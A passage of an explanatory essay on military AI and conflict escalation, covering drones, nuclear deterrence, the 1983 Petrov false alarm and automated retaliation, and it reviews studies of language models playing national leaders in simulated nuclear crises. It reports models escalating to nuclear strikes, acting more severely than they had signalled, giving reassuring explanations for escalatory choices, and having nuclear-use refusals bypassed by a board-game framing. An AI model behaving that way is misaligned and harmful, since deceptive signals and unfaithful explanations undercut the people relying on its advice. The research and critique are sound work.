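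Whether players knew the extent of the rival's AI had no statistically significant effect on how they responded in the opening crisis. More than 60 per cent of each group combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and economic measures, and nobody relied only on force. Players who didn't know the extent of the rival's AI tried harder to talk to the rival. CSIS argues that predictions of "flash wars" have not been properly tested, and that AI could calm a crisis by giving leaders better information.

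The first point is fair, but the CSIS game didn't test those predictions either, because its players had time to discuss their moves and no automated systems were reacting to one another. It tested whether knowing about a rival's AI makes experienced people more aggressive. With so few players, it could also have missed a large effect. If six of 15 people in one group had chosen to attack and 11 of 14 in the other, the difference would still have fallen just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

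Another RAND study, for the US Air Force, found that a single technology typically helps deterrence fail but is not the main cause. In the 2020 game, too, China had already declared that it would impose its will on the region when a machine first did something surprising.

### When using force costs less

A president who sends a pilot over hostile territory risks having to explain the pilot's death or negotiate his release. Sending a drone carries neither risk, so leaders may send one where they would not have sent a pilot. More missions mean more incidents, any of which could start a war.

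But the loss of a drone may also be easier to ignore. In *Wargame of Drones*, MIT political scientist Lin-Greenberg (2022) used war games in which national-security professionals faced the same crisis, except that the enemy shot down a drone in some games and a crewed aircraft in others. Lin-Greenberg found that drones make the use of force more frequent but help limit escalation, because players had less reason to avenge a machine.

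In June 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large and expensive surveillance drone. President Trump approved strikes in return, then called them off, saying they would have killed about 150 people and were out of proportion to the loss of a drone. The World's *Ladder theory* (2022) credits the absence of a crew with preventing a wider war. The absence of a crew may well have been decisive, although Trump may also have had other reasons to avoid a war with Iran.

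Drones raise the overall risk of war only if the increase in losses outweighs the lower risk from each loss. If losing a drone is a quarter as likely to start a war as losing a crewed aircraft, a state could lose up to four times as many drones as it once lost crewed aircraft without raising the total risk. The record so far is fairly reassuring. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes Lin-Greenberg as saying that leaders now use military force in a wider range of situations, but that the confrontations "are not necessarily escalating".

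These findings are about the loss of uncrewed aircraft, mostly ones flown by remote control, and may not hold when a machine kills people. In another of Lin-Greenberg's experiments, reported by MIT Better World, security experts were more likely to retaliate when a rival's AI mistakenly killed their troops than when a human analyst's error did. He suspects they were angry at the rival for leaving a life-and-death decision to a machine. If he is right, a government that blames its software for an accident could make the victim more likely to strike back.

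## Does military AI weaken nuclear deterrence?

Military AI could weaken nuclear deterrence by making a nuclear-armed state doubt that it could retaliate after an attack. Nobody has publicly shown that AI can find and destroy a large nuclear force, but a state might act on the fear of losing its force long before anyone could destroy it.

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. If both sides in a crisis have it, neither gains much by striking first, so both can wait. To retaliate, a state needs some weapons that survive, someone left who can order their use, and missiles that can get past the enemy's defences.

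AI could affect nuclear deterrence by helping an enemy track launchers and submarines, making early warning more or less reliable, taking over part of the decision to launch, or speeding up a conventional war so much that it threatens nuclear forces.

### Finding hidden missiles

States protect many of their nuclear missiles by keeping them on the move. A mobile launcher is a large lorry that can leave its garage and hide in a forest, and a missile submarine can stay underwater for months. An attacker who wants to avoid retaliation has to destroy all these launchers and submarines at about the same time.

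Michael Horowitz describes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* how AI might help find a rival's nuclear launchers and submarines. Drones could watch for launchers continuously, and software could combine their video with other intelligence quickly enough to follow individual vehicles. Sensors in narrow seas, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could report passing submarines.

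Suppose a state has 50 mobile launchers, and an attack has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5 per cent. If the attack has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, the chance that none survives rises to about 61 per cent. The table shows how these chances change with larger forces.

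| Chance of destroying each launcher | None of 50 survives | None of 100 survives | None of 300 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 61% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.8% | 90% | 82% | 55% |

Most of the danger comes from the last few percentage points of the attacker's success rate, which are also the hardest to gain. The attacker has to find a launcher, hit its current location, and destroy it. If each step works 97 per cent of the time, the attack succeeds against only 91 per cent of launchers. To reach 99 per cent, each step has to work about 99.7 per cent of the time.

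In a real attack, the launchers' chances of survival would not be independent. Software that mistakes one inflatable decoy for a launcher will probably mistake every decoy of that type. If the order to strike arrives 20 minutes late, all the launchers may have moved. A launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could by then be anywhere within a circle of more than 500 square kilometres, though roads would narrow the search.

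Shared failures like these can help either side. Suppose the attacker's tracking system has a 90 per cent chance of working perfectly and otherwise fails completely. Each launcher still has a 90 per cent chance of being hit, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.5 per cent to 90 per cent, and there is a 10 per cent chance that all 50 survive. A calculation that treats each launcher's survival as independent can therefore make a force look much safer than it is, for example if an enemy can locate every launcher by breaking into one communications network.

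Submarines protect a state against that kind of flaw, because an attacker needs different sensors to find them. If the state in the example also has two submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 20 per cent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying the whole arsenal falls from 61 per cent to about 2 per cent, even with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher.

Horowitz sees obstacles that better software alone would not remove. An attacker would have to track launchers across a large country while the enemy tried to hide them, and send their positions to weapons in time. Underwater drones would have to run quietly for long periods on small power supplies and communicate through water, which is difficult. Monitoring even British and Chinese submarines, which must pass through known chokepoints, would take a very large number of sensors. He accepts that the danger would grow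 if AI, batteries and communications all advanced faster than most experts expect.

A state that fears such tracking, rightly or wrongly, can respond by building more launchers. If it has 300 instead of 50, an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher has only a 5 per cent chance of destroying them all, but its rival must then worry about 250 more launchers.

### The false alarm of 1983

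On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported that American missiles were on their way. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the warning was false and reported a malfunction. He later explained that the system showed only five missiles, and he expected a real first strike to involve far more. The usual explanation is that the satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

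It is debatable how close the Petrov incident came to war. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) write in *Out of the Loop* that if Petrov had reported an attack, the Soviet leaders could have ordered immediate retaliation. He removed one serious risk of war, but he could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have caught the mistake by waiting for ground radars, which would have detected no missiles.

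A calculation shows why his scepticism made sense. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, and the warning system gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If the system detects 99 per cent of real attacks, an alarm has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of being real. In a crisis so severe that the chance of attack that day is 1 per cent, the same alarm is about 91 per cent likely to be real. The risk in September 1983 was somewhere in between, since Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month.

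If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, the two figures would rise to about 1 per cent and 99 per cent. The system would be much better, but an officer in peacetime should still disbelieve its alarms. He might find that harder if he knew how good the system was, because of the automation bias described earlier. A government might also decide that it no longer needed an officer to check the alarms.

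It would be hard to know whether the system was that good. Developers would have to train it on simulated attacks, because there are no records of real ones. An enemy might also hack it or feed it false signals. On the other hand, software that recognised a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think, and a more accurate system might have spared Petrov the decision.

Biased data can mislead leaders before there is any warning of an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it selected information that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggression. The program's results contributed to a scare in November 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during the NATO exercise Able Archer.

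### Perimeter and automated retaliation

Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leaders' deaths, used sensors to measure radiation, ground tremors and air pressure. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Schwartz and Horowitz treat its deployment as fact, but Horowitz acknowledges the disagreement in his 2026 article.

Accounts also differ on what the people at the end of the process had to do. In the version described earlier, people in a bunker would still have had to decide whether to launch. In another, Perimeter would have contacted the General Staff and waited for a reply. If none came, it would have given launch authority to local commanders and fired rockets that transmitted the order to attack. A commander who received that order might have thought that someone had already made the decision.

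A serious argument for automating nuclear retaliation is that a leader who is certain of it can wait out a doubtful warning, rather than firing at once for fear of losing everything. The American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response based on AI, because faster and stealthier weapons leave less time to decide.

The argument works only if the machine almost never makes a mistake. Requiring both a loss of contact and signs of an explosion, as Perimeter did, is much safer than relying on one sensor. But a nuclear accident near the capital could cause both at once.

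### Are threats more credible when a machine carries them out?

A government could also use automation to threaten an enemy. The economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear crises to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws out his steering wheel, he can no longer swerve, so the other must do so to avoid a crash. Perimeter could hardly have worked this way, because the Soviet Union kept it secret.

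Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea on 800 British citizens in September 2023. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. This warning did not mention nuclear weapons. Participants then read a second version, in which Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacked his forces with missiles or strike aircraft. About half read that Putin would make the final decision to launch, and the rest that an AI system would launch automatically.

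After the vague warning, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored it. After an explicit nuclear threat of either kind, 56 per cent thought so. Support for using missiles and aircraft fell from 54 to 45 per cent. People who read about the automated system put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. In the first group, 20 per cent strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 11 per cent in the second.

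The wording probably helped produce that gap, because participants in the automated group read that a computer, "rather than Putin", would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped those words in two later experiments, one with about 1,060 members of the public and one with 117 members of Parliament, and expected the gap to narrow as a result. All three experiments at least partly supported the idea that automated threats are more credible or more effective, but Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent", so a 12-point gap is probably not typical.

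Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real government would have good reason to doubt this, because Putin could announce an automatic launch and secretly keep a way to cancel it. Bluffing is the easiest way to make such a threat, and if enough leaders do it, nobody will believe a genuine one.

A threat can also provoke the people it is meant to frighten. Explicit nuclear threats increased support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament, although automating the threat made no significant difference to either in the first experiment. Members of the public thought an automated system was more likely to cause accidental nuclear use, but members of Parliament did not. Schwartz and Horowitz stress that their results are no reason to build an automated nuclear system. If both sides in a crisis give up the ability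 to back down, neither can avoid war.

### When a conventional war threatens nuclear forces

A state can damage an enemy's nuclear forces without meaning to. Suppose it uses AI to hunt conventional missile launchers, and some of the enemy's nuclear launchers look the same. If the enemy starts with 50 nuclear launchers and loses 10 per cent of the remainder each day, it will have about 24 after a week. The enemy sees its deterrent disappearing and wonders whether to use what is left, even though the attacker thinks it is fighting a conventional war.

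A government that feared AI could help an enemy prevent its nuclear retaliation might adopt launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles land. It might also authorize officers in advance to use nuclear weapons. Either would make retaliation harder to prevent. But launch on warning leaves less time to discover a false alarm, and advance authorization gives more people the power to start a nuclear war.

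Horowitz thinks this danger may be overstated, because nuclear plans already assume that a conventional war is going badly and that leaders have little time. He makes an exception for states whose nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, since an attack on one could disable the other. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) warns that AI-planned attacks could hit nuclear-related sites. It reports that India attacked such infrastructure during its 2025 war with Pakistan. Pakistan did not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so such an attack does not always lead to nuclear war.

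Cyberattacks could threaten command systems less visibly. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) in which many players who could exploit a flaw in the opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with that advantage launched a nuclear attack. This doesn't show that the flaw caused the attacks, since groups without that advantage might have attacked too. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems.

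### How trust in AI may change

Horowitz says people's trust in a new technology often goes through three stages. In the first, they expect too much of it and stop looking for its mistakes. He thinks the risk to strategic stability is greatest at this stage, because armed forces might rely on a warning system that isn't ready, or overrate their surveillance and take chances as a result.

Disappointments and accidents can then produce a "trust gap", in which people trust the technology less than it deserves. During the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to newer but mature breech-loading and repeating rifles, which probably hurt their army's performance. A government that distrusted a good warning system might similarly miss a chance to detect a false alarm. As people gain experience with the technology, their expectations come to match what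 it can do.

This account seems plausible for most military technology, but the last stage may be hard to reach in nuclear warning. People learn how far to trust a system by watching it succeed and fail, and nobody has watched one detect a real nuclear attack. Developers may also replace the software before its operators have got used to it. Horowitz suggests that slightly too much distrust could be useful as protection against automation bias.

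### Which states would take the risk?

Horowitz argues that the choice will depend mainly on how confident a state is that it can retaliate. A confident state has little to gain from a faster but less reliable system, but a state that fears losing its whole force in the first hour may accept the risk of an accident.

The United States is the best example of a state confident in its nuclear deterrent. Its submarines are very hard to find, and its senior officials have shown little enthusiasm for putting AI at the core of nuclear operations. The US Air Force also decided against flying its new B-21 bomber without a crew. But American surveillance and precision weapons are a large part of what other states fear. The United States may therefore give those states more reason to automate their nuclear launches, even if it has little reason to automate its own.

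Russia considers its conventional forces weaker than America's, so it may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. In 2018 Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle, now known as Poseidon, that would carry a nuclear weapon. In theory it could wait near an enemy's coast for years. Horowitz notes that people dispute whether it exists and how close it is to deployment. He also thinks uncrewed nuclear-armed vehicles could make retaliation more reliable for a country with few nuclear weapons, though nobody would be on board to correct a mistake.

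Russia has thousands of warheads, so fear of losing its weapons can't fully explain its interest in automation. The Soviet Union had even more when it developed Perimeter. Its leaders evidently worried about dying before they could order retaliation. Horowitz's theory fits this case only if confidence in retaliation includes confidence in the chain of command.

China has had a smaller nuclear force than the United States or Russia, and its submarines have to pass through known chokepoints, so it has more reason to fear better tracking. It is also expanding its arsenal quickly. More launchers would make a disarming attack much harder and reduce the temptation to automate, but would also alarm Washington.

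North Korea has more reason than any of them to fear a disarming attack. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) gives an estimate of 60 to 100 nuclear weapons in July 2026, and the capacity to make material for about 7 to 18 more a year. Article 89 of the constitution North Korea revised in March lets Kim Jong Un delegate nuclear use to the command of his nuclear forces. North Korea did not publish the text online until November (Cole, 2026, *North Korea drops new constitution*).

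Some reports overstated the text. The headline of Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* describes an automatic strike if Kim dies, but the clause that requires a strike "automatically and immediately" is in a separate law on nuclear policy and applies if an enemy attack endangers the nuclear command system. The wording does not show that a computer would launch the missiles, and officers with standing orders could do it.

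Bulin suggests that North Korea changed its constitution in response to the American capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026 and the killing of Iran's supreme leader in February. Those events may explain why Kim wanted a clear right to delegate, but they can't explain the automatic clause, which North Korea had already passed into law in 2022.

North Korean leader Kim Jong Un called in September for more AI in his weapons, and in October his government claimed to have tested an AI-guided torpedo. Yeni Safak's *North Korea tests AI-assisted torpedo system* cites a South Korean analyst who doubted that the North could make such a fast torpedo quiet enough. A torpedo that picks out its target isn't evidence that AI has any part in launching nuclear weapons.

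Dictators may have a further motive to automate, because they often distrust their own soldiers. Horowitz suggests that an autocrat could use algorithms to reduce the number of people who might refuse an order to launch. But a ruler who wants to make every decision himself may also be unwilling to delegate this one to a machine.

### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly supported human control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements.

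| State | Recent statement | Position |
|---|---|---|
| United States | May 2026 | Keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and executing the president's decisions |
| Russia | 2026 | Human involvement and judgement play a decisive role, under the country's top leaders |
| China | November 2025 | People take ultimate responsibility, and all relevant weapons stay under human control |
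| United Kingdom | 2022, reaffirmed in 2024 | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| France | 2022, noted again in 2026 | The same commitment as the United Kingdom |
| India | February 2026 | Decisions on nuclear weapons stay under human control |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution | Supports meaningful human control and urges other nuclear states to endorse it |

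China and the United States also affirmed the principle together in 2024. The Association lists no statement from Israel or North Korea.

These promises leave room for AI to shape the decisions that humans make. If an AI system reports an attack, ranks four responses and gives a president five minutes to pick one, the president still makes the decision, but software has determined most of what he knows and all the options he sees. The American, British and French wording covers the information behind a decision, while India's covers only the decision itself. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, finds little clarity about national positions or what states mean by human control.

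In 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against the resolution. Four of them have promised not to remove people from the decision to launch missiles, so the votes against don't mean that these countries plan to let machines make it. The resolution also covered the systems that carry warnings and orders, where governments are more likely to want AI.

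## What do AI models do when they play national leaders in war games?

A government that leaves the final nuclear decision to people may still ask a language model for advice in a crisis. To learn what that advice might be, researchers have had models play national leaders or their advisers in simulated conflicts. The results vary greatly with the test's design. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 escalated to the level of nuclear strikes in every game with a deadline in one study, but almost never recommended using nuclear weapons in another.

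### The first experiments

In an early experiment of this kind, published in 2024 as *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues invented eight nations, put a copy of the same model in charge of each, and let them interact for 14 turns. A nation could do anything from negotiating to launching a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models this way. Most of the models escalated, some had their nations build up arms against one another, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons. The escalation was often sudden, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict it.

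*Human vs. Machine*, also from 2024, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with 214 national-security experts. The experts played in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options, and the models simulated the same teams. The models agreed with the experts on many choices but could be more aggressive. Changing the scenario significantly affected the models' choices, but telling a model that its players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, did not.

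### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three frontier models against one another in simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in all.

The two sides were invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had more warheads and a cautious president, while Beta had a bigger army and a premier whom the briefing described as unpredictable. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it would do (its signal) and chose what it actually did (its action), which could differ from the signal. Both sides chose at the same time.

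The models could choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw each action described in words, but not the number Payne used to rank it. On his scale, all-out conventional war is 100, a limited nuclear strike is 450 and strategic nuclear war is 1,000. The side that took the more severe action gained territory, and a side with a large enough lead won the game.

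Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, even just announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more severe. Only that model was told the change was an accident.

The table shows how far each model climbed. Each has 14 appearances, because a game against itself counts twice.

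| Level reached at least once | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or higher) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited nuclear strike (450 or higher) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities (850 or higher) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side reached level 450 or higher in 95 per cent of the games. The share in which someone used a nuclear weapon may be slightly lower, because two of the levels above 450 are threats to destroy cities. Payne mentions three times when a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

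Strategic nuclear war happened three times. Gemini deliberately chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which its briefing warned of an imminent enemy first strike. The other two times, an accident escalated a less severe choice by GPT-5.2. Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 "chose" strategic war, but he makes clear in the main text that it did not.

In about 650 choices, the models never picked any of the eight conciliatory actions. The mildest action they chose was returning all forces to where they started, which they did 45 times. Nuclear strikes and threats to destroy cities rarely made an opponent back down. In the 28 cases where a model went to 450 or higher on the escalation scale and the game continued, the opponent de-escalated four times.

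The models' signals were a poor guide to what they would do in the most dangerous moments. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels they were more severe than it had signalled in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time.

### What the deadlines changed

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. It reached 450 in one of six open-ended appearances and in all eight with a deadline. If the appearances were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand, but two of them came from the same game, so they weren't quite independent. Claude won all six of its open-ended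 games against other models but only two of six with a deadline.

Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's usual restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of training that rewards answers people rate highly. Raters tend to prefer peaceful answers, so the model might learn to avoid escalation unless the pressure is severe. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

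Only some scenarios had deadlines, so the effect of a deadline is hard to separate from the effect of the scenario. The open-ended games were about keeping allies and rising and declining powers. Two of the four deadline scenarios were about national survival, which might lead to nuclear strikes even without a deadline. But another was about mining rights, and GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear strikes in both of its games in that scenario. Payne also says that in earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 held back even when the briefing said that survival required striking first. The deadline therefore probably made much of the difference, although Payne doesn't say how many of those earlier rounds there were.

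It is less clear what this means outside a game. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, restraint can benefit players as long as they expect to meet again. On the last turn of a game with a known end, a nuclear strike can win territory without risking retaliation. Real leaders face ultimatums too, but their rivals can still retaliate after the deadline.

### Did the rules push play upwards?

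The scoring almost certainly encouraged escalation. If one side starts an all-out conventional war and the other makes a limited nuclear strike, the second gains territory. Fighting wears down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths don't affect the score. A side that makes a concession loses territory unless its opponent concedes even more. The models couldn't see the numbers assigned to the actions, but they saw the balance of territory every turn, so they could learn that harsher moves gained territory.

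Payne finds it "puzzling" that no model ever made a concession, but the game's rules make this less puzzling. Another rule rewarded using nuclear weapons first, because a threat to destroy cities had its full effect on territory only if one side had already used a nuclear weapon. The scoring can't explain everything, though, because GPT-5.2 kept losing open-ended games when escalating further might have prevented defeat.

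The accident rule pushed in the same direction, since accidents only made actions more severe. They happened in 86 per cent of the games. A nuclear threat is one step below a limited nuclear strike, so a threat could become a strike by accident. If a model makes five threats in a game, each with a 10 per cent chance of an accident, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one becomes a strike. The figures for strategic war include GPT-5.2's two accidents, so those for limited strikes presumably include accidents too. Real accidents can also prevent escalation. An order may fail to get through, or an officer may doubt a warning, as Petrov did in 1983.

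The wording of the scenarios may have mattered as much as the rules. The first-strike briefing included the statement that success "requires decisive nuclear action", so a model that struck was partly following its briefing. When Gemini played Beta, its remarks that its unpredictability was "a tool" repeated its briefing, even though they sound like strategy.

Payne rejects the charge that he steered the models, noting that each played both sides and that they behaved very differently under the same Cold War framing. This is a good argument that the setting doesn't explain the differences between the models. But the setting could still have made all three escalate more, so his argument doesn't show that the overall rates of escalation are realistic. Testing that would require running the games with different scoring, or with people in the same roles.

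Some groups of human players also launched nuclear attacks in the war games by Schneider and colleagues mentioned earlier. Those games were too different from Payne's to show how often people would do so in his, but they suggest that the rate wouldn't be zero.

### Asking for advice one question at a time

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues at CSIS and Scale AI (2026) asked eight models to advise real states on 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Each scenario involves a single recommendation, with no score, opponent or later turns. In one, China has destroyed half of America's nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes. The model can recommend avoiding escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons.

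Each escalation question came in three versions, one of which had no extra wording. The other two added a sentence about a threat to the state's survival and a sentence that raised a nuclear strike as an option, strategic in one version and smaller and tactical in the other. The table shows the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons.

| Model | No extra wording | Survival threat and strategic strike mentioned |
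|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16% | 24% |
| ERNIE 4.5-300B | 8% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 13% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 21% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13% | 17% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10% | 10% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14% | 17% |

Only the increases for DeepSeek, GLM and GPT-5.2 were statistically significant. Mentioning a tactical strike instead had a significant effect only on DeepSeek. Almost all of these answers were threats. Claude never recommended nuclear use, and each of the other models recommended it in less than 2 per cent of its answers.

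These rates are per answer, whereas Payne's much higher rates are per game a model played, so the two can't be compared directly. A game in his tournament averaged about 16 turns, or 31 choices by the two sides together. If each choice had a 1.9 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, the highest rate in the benchmark, about 45 per cent of games would include at least one. A model that rarely chooses a nuclear strike on any single question can therefore still be likely to use a nuclear weapon at some point in a long crisis.

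The length of the games doesn't explain the whole gap. Payne's figures imply that the models went to 450 or higher in 5 to 11 per cent of their choices. At least 40 per cent of choices were nuclear signalling or higher, while 8 to 23 per cent of benchmark answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The categories don't match exactly, because Payne's includes milder steps such as moving weapons forward. The remaining gap probably comes from the scoring, the accidents, the deadlines and the way one side's escalation prompts the other's. This last factor would be present in a real crisis, but a test made up of single questions leaves it out.

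The models' advice on the benchmark also varied when a question was repeated. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options, so an official who wanted support for a nuclear threat could sometimes get it by asking again.

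The country being advised mattered more than the extra wording. Averaged across the models, 31 per cent of answers advising North Korea recommended a nuclear option, compared with 10 per cent for the United States. The difference may be partly sensible, since some states' real policies involve threatening nuclear use early, and many answers about China cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues rightly avoid calling the difference a bias, because they have no neutral answer to measure it against. They also have no human answers to the same questions, so nobody can say whether 10 or 20 per cent is high.

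### The same question in Japanese

Changing the language of a question can affect a model's answer more than changing the story. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models the last move of a ten-round game. Each model advised Alpha, which had already armed its nuclear weapons, against Beta, which had none. Launching destroyed Beta and won the game at once, with no possibility of retaliation.

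Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching less often in Japanese than in English. When Alpha was far ahead and had no need to launch, Sonnet's rate fell from 40 per cent of runs in English to none in Japanese, and when the two sides were level, it fell from 93 to 17 per cent. When Alpha could win only by launching, Sonnet's rate barely changed, from 97 to 90 per cent, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 90 to 43 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate also fell when Alpha was far ahead, from 53 to 13 per cent.

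GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in at least 83 per cent of runs in every language and situation. Gemini 3 Flash also launched often, but its rate varied more. The Japanese effect appeared only in models that already hesitated in English.

A Claude model had translated the prompts, so a subtle difference in the translation might have caused the effect. Touchent tested this with Sonnet by keeping the prompt in English and telling the model which language to reason in. Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese, a difference that translation can't explain. But the instruction to reason in English had raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent, even though it had nothing to do with war.

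In Japanese, Sonnet's explanations more often mentioned civilian lives and moral consequences, though the prompt mentioned neither. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons includes more of the victims' experience, and that models pick this up in training. That is plausible, but he couldn't inspect the training data to check.

We can learn little about real crises from the launch rates, because the game didn't penalize launching. Touchent framed it as a board game partly because several models refused to answer when he asked them directly about nuclear use. Changing the framing was enough to get past those refusals, which were a safeguard of sorts.

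### Comparing models with people

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models with groups of American graduate students who had played four crisis simulations in their courses. One simulation was about the Arctic, one about the Middle East, one about China and Taiwan, and one about a wildfire. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Mistral 3 and Qwen 3.5-Plus, and they got the same briefings and lists of actions as the students.

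In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time, with Gemini and Claude the closest. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. That is hardly better than chance, since each decision had three to six options and picking at random would have matched the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time. Another group of students might also have disagreed with the first, so the low agreement doesn't show that the models chose badly.

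The models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, and the students escalated as well. Yet the models mostly explained their choices in terms of stability and cooperation, and Solopova and colleagues found little adversarial reasoning in the explanations. A model's reassuring explanation is therefore weak evidence that it chose cautiously. In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 described a set of nuclear strikes as "controlled" on the same turn that an accident escalated them into strategic nuclear war.

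### From a game to a government

GPT-5.2 is the best illustration of how much depends on the test, because all three nuclear studies used it.

| Test | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|
| Payne, open-ended games | Reached the level of nuclear strikes in 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne, games with a deadline | Reached that level in 8 of 8 appearances |
| Jensen and colleagues, single questions | Recommended nuclear use in fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers |
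| Touchent, last move in English with Alpha ahead | Launched in every run |

The tests show that a model's advice can change with a deadline, a language or an added sentence, so no single row should be taken as the model's true character. They also show that models differ when they face the same test. An armed force choosing a model could reject one whose answers vary widely, or at least run its own tests under pressure as well as in calm conditions.

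None of the tests shows how a government with AI advisers would behave. A minister decides what to ask the AI, hears from other people and can ignore the AI's answer. Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft-identification experiment suggests that AI advice has some influence on people's decisions but is far from determining them. Governments' AI systems also have their own instructions, documents and tools, any of which could change the advice.

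A better experiment would give the same crisis to many teams of experienced officials and randomly assign an AI adviser to half of them. More escalation by the teams with advisers would be much stronger evidence than any number of games between models. Jensen and colleagues call for research on people and models working together, and for expert answers to their own questions. Payne wants larger tournaments and crises with more than two sides, which a May 2026 experiment has since tried.

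The models are also changing quickly, and none of these four studies tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google launched or announced in September 2026. The three nuclear studies also left out Grok, which a Pentagon official credited with a part in the bombing of Iran, though the comparison with students included it.

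## Is the risk greater with more than two powers?

A rivalry among several great powers is probably more dangerous than one between two, mainly because a war between any two of them can draw in the rest. It is much less clear that having more rivals leads to war more often.

Political scientists call a system bipolar if two great powers dominate it and multipolar if more than two do. They have argued since the 1960s about which is safer. The question matters again because some of them think the bipolar world is gone for good. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer says a "new multipolarity" began in 2017, according to the magazine India's World.

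### The case for two and the case for many

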